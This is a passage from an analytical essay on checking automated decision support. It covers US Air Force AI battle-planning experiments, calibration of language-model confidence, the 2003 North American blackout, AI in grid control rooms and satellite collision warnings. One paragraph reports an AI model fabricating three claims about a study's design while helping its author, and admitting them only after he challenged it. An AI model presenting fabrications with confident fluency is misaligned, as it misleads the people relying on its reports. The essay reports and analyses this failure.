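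| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Write full plans with supporting forces | Staff from three countries | Under 1 minute; staff took 19 | More than the staff | 97% for the best tool; 48% for the staff |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One team's pace a week earlier | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one | No figure | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write plans | Runs without the software | No figure | No figure | No figure |

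In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that staff in the first exercise worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Practice on the first scenario may explain part of the improvement. If the software's error rate matched the staff's, the number of invalid options tripled along with the number of valid ones.

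In DASH 2, about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to over 90%, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). About two-thirds of its bad recommendations therefore had the same cause. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the exercise, gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide a target from the sensor. If a tool ignores the weather, all its options may share the mistake, and an officer will not find it by comparing them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

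The volume of output also made checking difficult. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per option, reading one tool's output would take a person more than 100 hours. The tools ranked their options, so in practice the ranking determined which ones anyone examined.

DASH 3 produced the software's best result. The Air Force ran the exercise and judged the plans itself. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed several reservations. Most of the staff knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and they had only one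 hour to work on them. They worked under deliberate stress with unfamiliar data, and often forgot details from a briefing of about 20 pages. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data beforehand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is also the best result among seven teams, while the 48% describes the staff as a whole. If seven tools each wrote 30 plans and had a true accuracy of 80%, the top score would be about 90% by chance. A 10-point gain from chance would explain only a small part of the 49-point gap, so the best tool probably planned better than these staff in these conditions. The exercise did not show that programmers had fixed the kind of mistake seen in DASH 2, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. Staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

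In MASH, one tool's output became the next tool's input. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only 73% of the finished plans are free of error, rising to 91% if each tool is right 97% of the time. Henley (2026) explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the participants acted as expert evaluators, looking for faults in the software's logic. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund described early trends while the data analysis was still under way, and he mentioned only speed and the number of options.

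The division of labour between people and software is also changing. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a person "in the loop", who helps to develop the decision, from one "on the loop", who makes some final decisions after the computer has produced and ranked all the recommendations. Both arrangements are decision support, but a person who did not help build the options is less likely to know which factors the software left out.

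### Why a plan is harder to verify than an identification

When a commander chooses a battle plan, nobody can check whether it will succeed, because that depends on what the enemy does next. Even afterwards, nobody can observe what a different plan would have achieved. Identifying an aircraft is different because it is already either friendly or hostile. The Patriot crew that fired on the RAF Tornado in 2003 did not know which it was, but another source could have supplied the answer.

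In *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a good standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. He considers it a poor standard for plans, since a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation. He borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King between "puzzles", which have a right answer, and "mysteries", which do not. For mysteries he would assess "fit", meaning whether people and software together notice what matters, explain it plausibly and revise their view as events unfold.

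The DASH results support only part of this. The judges sorted plans into workable and unworkable without carrying any of them out. An infrared weapon is a bad choice under thick cloud whatever the enemy does. Questions of fuel, range and aircraft availability are also puzzles inside a larger mystery, and a reliability figure is meaningful for them. CSET similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct data are lacking. The 97% score in DASH 3 therefore measures whether planners could have carried out the plans, and is little evidence that the plans would have beaten an enemy.

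Software's forecasts can also be tested in bulk. If a program gives each of 100 enemy moves a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. The forecasts can be checked after the decisions are made, but the test requires many comparable cases, and there are few in war.

Pfaff's argument is more convincing for the choice between two workable plans. If one type of plan succeeded 60% of the time and another 50%, then by a standard calculation an army would have to use each type nearly 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the same problem weakens Pfaff's alternative. He wants commanders to assess fit over repeated cycles of decision and feedback, and they could learn little about fit from a handful of noisy results.

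Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Whether this is true depends on how much the software improves. If a tool is right 70% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 6% of its plans are wrong after review. A tool that is right 90% of the time does worse if reviewers catch nothing, because 10% of its plans are wrong. A tool that is right 97% of the time leaves 3% wrong, so it is safer than the first tool even with no effective review, provided that staff do not use it for many more plans.

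### Internal probabilities and stated confidence

An officer who cannot verify a plan may want to know the software's level of confidence in it. The companies in the DASH exercises are anonymous, and the Air Force has not said how much of their software consists of language models, although Ohlund has discussed the risk of hallucinations from such models. Language models are likely to matter more in future. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on them may be the best tools for battlefield management, and quotes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that promises AI agents for "campaign planning to kill chain execution".

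A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can treat the probability of the letter "B" as the model's confidence in that answer. For a longer answer, they can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, or take their geometric mean so that long answers do not automatically score lower. If an answer has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.98.

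Both numbers measure how likely the model was to produce those particular words, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model could give nearly all its probability to answers that name a bridge as the target, but divide that probability among "strike the bridge", "attack the bridge" and several other wordings.

Stated confidence, such as "90%", is text the model generates when someone asks how sure it is. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities but poorly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse. Users mostly rely on stated confidence and on behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. They often have no alternative, because many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities.

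Researchers can test both kinds of confidence on questions with known answers, using the expected calibration error. Another measure, the Brier score, does not require them to group the answers by confidence:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options scores 0.1875 on average if they report 25% confidence and 0.75 if they report 100%.

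Studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are more accurate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the measuring method can reverse the result even for the same answers. The result also depends on language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the two were about equally well calibrated on a multiple-choice test in English, but on the same test in African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Both are very poor, and an officer working in one of those languages would see the stated confidence, which had the larger error.

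### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they were overconfident on average. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. The gap was widest on hard questions. In one task, the models guessed how long a person would live and gave the chance that the guess was close. They put the chance of being within one year of the correct answer at 34.2% on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models were often underconfident.

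Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing every answer and reporting the true chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was newer than several models that beat it, so a buyer cannot assume a recent release is well calibrated.

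A model's most confident answers matter most, because people are least likely to check them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their own confidence. At the highest rating, confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1.

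Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a less reassuring pattern in work closer to a staff officer's. He gave models from six companies 41 questions that required searching financial documents and combining facts from several of them. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or above out of 100. Confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% were right. With the costs in the first section's example, a check costs 50 and is worth 144 at the true accuracy, but an operator who believed the 98% would value it at 16 and skip it.

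Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it stated a confidence of 90 or above and the folder held only relevant documents, its answers were right 95% of the time, which matched its stated confidence. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, making the folder more like a military staff's files, accuracy fell to 89% but average confidence dropped by only one point, to 93.5.

Sánchez's grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing, so the real gaps may be smaller. In the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers from all six models in the cluttered folder had a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%.

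GPT-5.2's excellent calibration result on proofs and GPT-5.6-sol's poor one on documents show that a good result in one test is weak evidence about another. They do not show that calibration got worse, because the models and tasks differed. None of these tests involved battle plans, which mostly lack the known answers a calibration test needs.

### How readers respond to wording

Even a well-calibrated model helps only if its readers can tell its good answers from its bad ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

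The researchers then varied the wording so that an explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence, and for each question they selected the version that matched the model's internal confidence. This brought readers' confidence closer to the answers' real accuracy for all three models and made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The statistical evidence for the second improvement was very strong in two of the three experiments and moderate in the third. The researchers selected from responses they had already collected and did not test a working system, so the result shows what matched wording could achieve.

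This remedy depends on the confidence score behind the wording. If a model assigns 98% confidence to almost every answer, matching the wording to the score will make almost every answer sound certain. Adding the same caution to every answer would not help readers decide which ones to check first.

In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and these made battle managers more confident in their decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The added confidence is useful if good plans come with better reasons than bad ones. But an explanation that leaves out the weather can be as long and fluent as one that includes it, and the reader sees only the factors the software mentions.

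Accurate details can make false ones more credible. While Sánchez was writing his paper with Fable 5's help, the model gave him correct tables of results and, in the same tone, three false claims about the study's design. He challenged inconsistencies in its account of the design, and the model admitted the fabrications after he had checked the source documents. This single incident doesn't show how often such errors happen, but a staff officer who verified only the numbers would have missed all three false claims.

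### Abstaining, repeated sampling and citing sources

A model can abstain, that is, decline to answer and leave the question to a person. None of the models in Sánchez's test did so, though his scoring gave no credit for it. His figures for the case where the relevant documents were mixed with others can be used to calculate what would have happened if the software had withheld every answer with a confidence score below 90 or no score at all.

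| | GPT-5.6-sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 123 | 122 |
| Wrong answers in total | 26 | 27 |
| Answers withheld | 5 | 41 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong answers that still get through | 22 | 9 |

The two models made almost the same number of mistakes, but the rule would have stopped two-thirds of Fable 5's and fewer than a sixth of GPT-5.6-sol's. However, a person would have to answer a third of the questions put to Fable 5. In DASH 3 the staff needed about 19 minutes to write plans by hand, so a commander under time pressure may be unable to accept many abstentions.

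Language models can sometimes recognise questions they cannot answer. ConfidenceBench included questions such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and the best-calibrated models correctly treated their answers as guesses. But AbstentionBench, a 2025 study cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, found that training models to reason at length can make them worse at declining to answer.

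Repeated sampling means asking the same model a question several times and treating agreement as a sign of confidence. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. If a shared cause makes all five answers wrong together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the wrong answers look especially convincing because they are unanimous. For example, a DASH 2 tool that left out cloud cover would probably have left it out every time.

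The evidence on sampling is mixed. One earlier study covered in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that agreement among samples was more accurate than stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a variant that takes the most common answer and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. Its calibration error was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Additional training in stating confidence reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2. Sampling alone therefore left large errors, especially on unfamiliar questions, where a planner would need the most help.

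Asking models from different companies should make the errors only somewhat more independent. When at least one of Sánchez's six models got a question wrong, a majority of them did so 47% of the time under the original grading and 14% of the time under the provisional one. Under both gradings, the models tended to fail on the same questions. Plans also have to be compared by content, since two staffs or two programs could describe the same attack in different words.

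Citations give the reader something to check. Sánchez required his models to list the files behind each answer, and in the cluttered folder they still got between 20% and 33% of questions wrong. He did not test them without this requirement, so it may have prevented some errors. He argues that a citation is of little use until someone has confirmed that the document supports the specific claim, so the reader must be able to open the document. At Minab, a citation would have passed this check, because the database entry described the school as a military site.

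Citations can help an officer check the parts of a battle plan that depend on available facts. A plan that includes an infrared weapon can cite the weapon's data sheet and the latest weather forecast, and an officer can compare the two in a minute. A prediction that the enemy will retreat can cite past behaviour, but no document can confirm it before the attack.

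## Power-grid control rooms: the 2003 blackout and AI advice today

Grid operators receive new measurements of their network every few seconds, but on 14 August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The failure of a few power lines then grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Control rooms have since begun to use AI, which can also fail without alerting operators.

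### What a grid operator sees

Equipment at power stations and substations reports voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers, the large switches that disconnect a line. Nobody could watch them all at once, so software raises an alarm when a breaker opens or a reading passes a limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the main source on the blackout, compares these alarms to the warning lights in a car.

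The measurements cover only part of the network and contain errors. A program called a state estimator fills the gaps by finding the set of voltages *x* that best fits the measurements. In the standard method, this is the set that makes the following sum as small as possible:

*J*(*x*) = Σ [*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*)]² / *σ*ᵢ²

Here *z*ᵢ is a measurement, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the value that a model of the network predicts for it, and *σ*ᵢ is its typical error. The model has to include the lines that are actually in service. Suppose two identical lines supply a city with 600 megawatts (MW), and one fails and the other carries everything. If the model still includes both lines, its best fit is 300 MW on each, which is wrong by 300 MW for both. With a typical error of 10 MW, *J* is 1,800, when a correct model would give about 1. A value that high is a warning to the operator not to use the estimate.

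Contingency analysis starts from the estimate and simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn. The grid is secure if it can lose any one of them without overloading the rest. If it was not secure, the industry's rules gave operators 30 minutes to make it secure.

### How the alarms failed

FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, ran the control room where the alarms failed. The Midwest ISO (MISO) was its reliability coordinator, meaning it monitored the networks of several utilities. American Electric Power (AEP) was a neighbouring utility, and PJM was AEP's coordinator.

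| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator gives an unusable result |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down | FirstEnergy runs no contingency analysis |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP telephones FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
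| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | MISO telephones FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | A FirstEnergy operator reports a computer fault at 15:42 |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips | The cascade begins |

FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm and that new data piled up behind it. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes a bug in four million lines of code. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The program, still faulty, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

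The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room that alarms were coming through. The operators had not reported any missing alarms because they did not know any were missing.

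Most of the control system was still collecting valid data. An operator who looked through the right screens could have found the open breakers, but with no alarms there seemed to be no reason to look. Some paper charts in the control room had also stopped updating. Their pens kept drawing a straight line at the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed.

### The warnings by telephone

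At 14:32, AEP called FirstEnergy about the Star–South Canton line, which it had seen trip and reconnect. The call gave FirstEnergy a chance to discover the fault before it had permanently lost any major line, but its operator had no record of the event and did not pursue it. When AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its substation, the operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. AEP's staff then began to doubt their own evidence and decided a minute later to treat it as a "fluke".

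More calls came after the second line failed. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes three times and warned that it might not be able to keep running. FirstEnergy's operators began to accept that something was wrong, but they thought the problem was on someone else's network. One said, "I'm not showing anything." As late as 15:56, when PJM called about an overloaded line, they concluded that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

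Tree trimmers had seen a power line touch a tree, but the report that reached the control room at 15:45 named a different line nearby. The operator checked that line and saw, correctly, that it was carrying power, which made the warning easy to dismiss.

FirstEnergy's operators should have used the calls as an independent check on their alarm display, since AEP and the power plants had their own instruments. Instead, they relied on the display to judge each call. They also rarely told one another what they had heard. Some worked across a hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and the control room had no wall map of the network, which might have helped them see a pattern in the failures.

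### Why the regional coordinator did not catch it

MISO had the data to see FirstEnergy's problems but could not interpret it in time. Its state estimator failed at 12:15 because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00. He had turned off the program's automatic five-minute cycle to do this and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

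Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the cycle, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02, and the model did not include the outage. At 15:09 an engineer suspected that line, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the wrong model fit. MISO then called PJM, learned that the line was out, and had a usable result at 15:41, when FirstEnergy was losing its third major line.

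The estimator showed that its results were unusable, but a simpler MISO program for monitoring key groups of lines made a confident error. It still treated Harding–Chamberlin as working, so it predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper failed. MISO also received a message that Harding–Chamberlin's breakers had opened, but its software did not identify this as the loss of a line. MISO learned of the loss that evening, while reviewing the log.

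### When action could still have stopped the cascade

The Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57, turning a regional problem into a cascade. By about 16:12, much of the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands, too quickly for any control room to have coordinated a response.

Until then, operators could have prevented the blackout by load-shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers. The task force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have saved the Sammis–Star line and averted the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand at the time, and 2.4% of the 61,800 MW in the affected area. A smaller cut before 15:41 would also have kept Sammis–Star in service, though it might not have saved Star–South Canton, which was already touching a tree.

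FirstEnergy may not have been able to shed 1,500 MW in the time it had left once it understood the problem. The utility had 94 minutes from AEP's first call, but only 24 remained when an operator told the computer staff that they had "something seriously sick". FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its emergency plans mainly covered power shortages, not overloaded lines. Because the alarms were silent, it lost most of the time in which a slow, manual response would have worked.

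AEP and PJM recognised an overload at about 15:35 and began arranging to reduce power trades by 350 MW. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and the task force found that this one would barely have helped, because most of the power on the overloaded line was going to local customers.

### Why silence seemed reassuring

FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission by taking the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. This is usually reasonable, because an alarm system that needed constant checking would be of little use, but a long silence on a busy day is evidence of a fault in the alarm system.

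Suppose that an alarm system, when working, gives one alarm every ten minutes on average, at random times, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has just failed. Bayes' rule, which an earlier section applied to missile warnings, gives the chance that the system has failed, depending on how long it has been silent.

| Time without an alarm | Chance of this if the system works | Chance that the system has failed |
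|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 0.3% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 2% |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 29% |
| 90 minutes | 0.01% | 89% |

FirstEnergy's alarms had been silent for 88 minutes when the operator reported the fault. How strongly silence suggests a fault depends heavily on the normal rate of alarms. On a quiet night with one alarm every two hours, an hour of silence would be almost no evidence of a fault. People are also poor at noticing when something has not happened, especially when they are busy, and these operators were dealing with falling voltages.

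A better solution is to send regular test signals, because a few missed ones reveal a fault within minutes. NORAD used such signals to check its lines in 1980, although their format made a faulty chip look like an attack. FirstEnergy's control system could have included an alarm for the failure of the alarm program, but it did not. The program had failed before, and the company had already decided to replace the whole system. NERC, the North American body that sets reliability standards for the grid, later required operators to have a monitor that detects such failures.

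NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) argued that the causes were the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, rather than events such as "the alarm processor failed". This is fair insofar as FirstEnergy had known its alarms could fail and had let trees grow into its lines. But NERC had a stake in the question. The task force found that NERC's rules had no detailed requirements for testing critical monitoring systems, and that it had no power to enforce the rules it had. Blaming the operators alone would also overlook the fact that their screens looked the same whether the alarm system was broken or the grid was healthy.

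### How control rooms use AI now

Grid companies use AI most for tasks where a person has time to correct it. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. It also reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasts, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

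AI that recommends what an operator should do next is at an earlier stage. Most of the six system operators from the United States, Europe and Australia that met in September 2024 were still exploring AI for operations, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024). ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, says in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can give operators recommendations "during critical moments", but this describes what the technology could do more than what Texas had installed. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that AI's potential would not be realised "overnight". In July 2026 the US Department of Energy was funding tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

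According to CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, companies typically use language models on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the control system, and use predictive models closer to the equipment. Some researchers want to bring language models into the control room, and NREL, a US national laboratory, has worked on one called eGridGPT.

The CISA guidance also applies to water treatment and other industrial plants. It describes models that run on local controllers to detect anomalies or balance loads, and models that detect early signs of equipment failure. But its list mixes established uses with potential ones and does not separate them by industry, so it is weak evidence of what a particular water company uses. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says companies are increasingly exploring AI.

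| Use | Stage | How a wrong output would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | In use at some utilities | Measured demand differs from the forecast within hours |
| Maintenance priorities and fault detection | In use at some utilities | A missed fault may stay hidden until the equipment fails |
| Recommended actions for operators | Mostly research and trials | The grid's response, possibly within minutes |
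| Language-model assistants | Mostly office work, with some control-room research | Someone checks the answer against the measurements |

Fault detection is the use most like FirstEnergy's alarms, because it shows nothing when the grid is sound. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, has studied AI as a way to reduce data overload and the mental load on operators. MISO could have used such help in 2003. Its contingency analysis reportedly listed several hundred problems at around 15:00, far too many to work through, although this is hard to reconcile with the finding that the program was effectively out of service then. But if AI also filtered alarms, the risk of misreading a quiet screen would grow. It could mean that the grid is sound, that the alarm system has failed, or that the filter has wrongly judged an alarm unimportant.

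The data source would matter as much as the model. A language model summarising FirstEnergy's alarm list on the afternoon of the blackout would have received an empty list, and could have produced a well-written report that nothing was wrong. A program that read the breaker positions directly would have had the data to detect the loss of the first line at 15:05, an hour before the cascade.

### Whether AI advice has already caused a wrong decision

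The CISA guidance warns that AI can mislead operators with plausible but false data and that operators may rely on it too much, but it doesn't cite an incident of either. There may have been incidents that the companies involved did not make public or did not recognise.

The task force could explain the 2003 blackout in such detail because it had telephone transcripts, computer logs and data from the protective equipment on each line. But one expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to establish afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. After a wrong switching decision, investigators at such a utility might be able to show what the operator did but not what advice was on the screen. They would probably call it human error, so a lack of reported AI incidents is a poor guide to how often they occur.

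### What the authorities advise

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Unlike the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, it is voluntary. Its advice on reliance and fallback includes the following:

- Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
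- Companies should set performance levels below which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check AI outputs against other sensors, such as voltage readings.
- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- Companies should log inputs and outputs, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

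The last point matters because most alarms about rare faults, like most missile warnings, will be false, and operators who get used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one.

The events of 2003 suggest two additions. A process can return to manual control only if someone knows that the software has failed, and FirstEnergy's diagnostics reported that everything was running. A more reliable test would send an artificial fault through the whole system and confirm that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. Operators who check other sources also need a rule for what to do when those sources disagree. FirstEnergy's operators had plenty of outside evidence, but nothing required them to inspect the breakers after a neighbour reported a trip that their own system had not shown.

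The guidance is weaker on errors of omission in its worked example, in which a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the example lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. It is probably more dangerous if the AI misses a failing generator and staff assume the generator is sound because they received no warning. The guidance does mention this danger in its discussion of dependence on AI.

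None of this advice appears to rest on tests of how operators behave. The main text of the CISA guidance cites no experiments with control-room staff, and it says it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for industrial control. Much of the advice is ordinary engineering practice, and the failures of 2003 support several parts of it. But it is a weak basis for assuming that a trained operator will catch a confident but wrong AI recommendation. Experiments with operators and nurses address that question more directly.

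Nuclear regulators have said less about what operators should do. The Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) describe their joint paper as neither a set of requirements nor guidance. Its topics include human factors and how to manage AI based on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. Ranking the risks this way is sensible, but the paper gives plant operators no binding rule on when to stop using an AI system.

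NERC's requirement for a monitor on the alarm program is narrower than any of this advice, but it addresses the exact failure of 2003. A similar requirement could apply to an AI model that detects faults, since operators need to know when it has stopped working even if they don't understand how it works.

### What automatic protection can and cannot stop

Some equipment acts regardless of what an operator or an AI system recommends. A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a line and opens the breaker when they indicate a short circuit. If an AI assistant recommended sending far too much power down a line, the relay could still disconnect the line before it burned out.

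This protects the line but moves its power to other lines, which may overload. The cascade of 2003 began in this way. The Sammis–Star relay measured apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current and falls sharply in a short circuit. There was no short circuit on Sammis–Star, but the voltage at one end had dropped to about 91% of normal and the current had risen to about 120% of the line's rating. Apparent impedance was therefore 76% of its value at normal voltage and rated current (0.91 / 1.20), low enough for the relay to react as if there were a fault. If operators had shed 1,500 MW of load, it would have been about 95%, based on the task force's figures.

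Fixed limits also depend on the assumptions behind them. The three major lines that FirstEnergy lost before Sammis–Star were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they touched trees. A program that compared power flows with ratings would have found no violation on any of them, and neither would an AI system that relied on the same ratings. The ratings were optimistic because FirstEnergy had assumed a cooling wind of 1.9 metres per second for many lines, but after 15:00 the wind in parts of the Akron area was between zero and 0.6 metres per second.

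A relay also cannot correct advice to do nothing. After the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, the network was still within its limits but could no longer safely lose another important line. If an AI assistant had wrongly called the network secure, its advice would not have pushed any line over its limit or triggered any protection. The correct response was to reduce the load, but a relay on a single line cannot tell when the network needs that.

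Automatic load-shedding can cover part of this gap. Some grids disconnect selected customers when voltage falls below a set level, without waiting for an alarm or an operator. FirstEnergy had no adequate system of this kind around Cleveland and Akron. The task force concluded that shedding the 1,500 MW automatically would have averted the blackout as well as shedding it by hand, and nobody in the control room would have needed to realise that the alarms had stopped.

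## Satellite collision warnings that reassure when the data are poor

When tracking data are poor enough, the standard estimate of the chance of a satellite collision falls, which can reassure operators much as a lack of alarms reassured Ohio's grid operators in 2003. The estimate comes from a fixed formula, not machine learning, and the arithmetic is correct. Specialists disagree about whether the low result is an error and what an operator should do about it.

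### How operators predict a close approach

Radars, telescopes and satellites' own navigation receivers measure where an object is at particular moments. Software fits an orbit to the measurements and projects it several days ahead. If two objects are due to pass near each other, the operator receives a conjunction data message, which includes their relative position, their combined size and the uncertainty in both positions (*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, 2025).

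The uncertainty comes from measurement errors and from forces that are hard to forecast, especially drag from the upper atmosphere, which varies with solar activity. The satellites are only metres across, but *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) reports that the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres, and kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

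NASA's analysts typically discover a close approach seven days ahead and update the forecast three times a day. About two days before the encounter, the operator has to decide whether to move the satellite. A common rule is to act if the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Oktenli (2026) points out in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that passing this threshold at the European Space Agency (ESA) starts several teams preparing a manoeuvre but does not order one. NASA also leaves the decision to each satellite's operator, so both agencies use the calculation as decision support.

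The objects usually pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight during the encounter. Analysts can therefore work in a flat plane at right angles to the relative motion. Let *d* be the predicted miss distance in that plane, *R* the combined radius of the two objects, and *σ* the typical error in their relative position. If *σ* is the same in every direction and much larger than *R*, the probability of a collision is:

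*P* ≈ (*R*²/2*σ*²)·exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²)

This is the height of a bell-shaped curve at distance *d* from its centre, multiplied by the area of a disc of radius *R*.

### Why worse data lower the probability

The table shows how the result depends on *σ* when *R* is 10 metres and the predicted miss distance is 200 metres. The last column gives the chance that the estimate would exceed the 10⁻⁴ threshold for two satellites that really are on course for a head-on collision.

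| Uncertainty *σ* | *P* for a predicted miss of 200 m | *P* for a predicted direct hit | Chance of a warning before a real head-on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 99.5% |
| 141 m | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 96% |
| 500 m | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |

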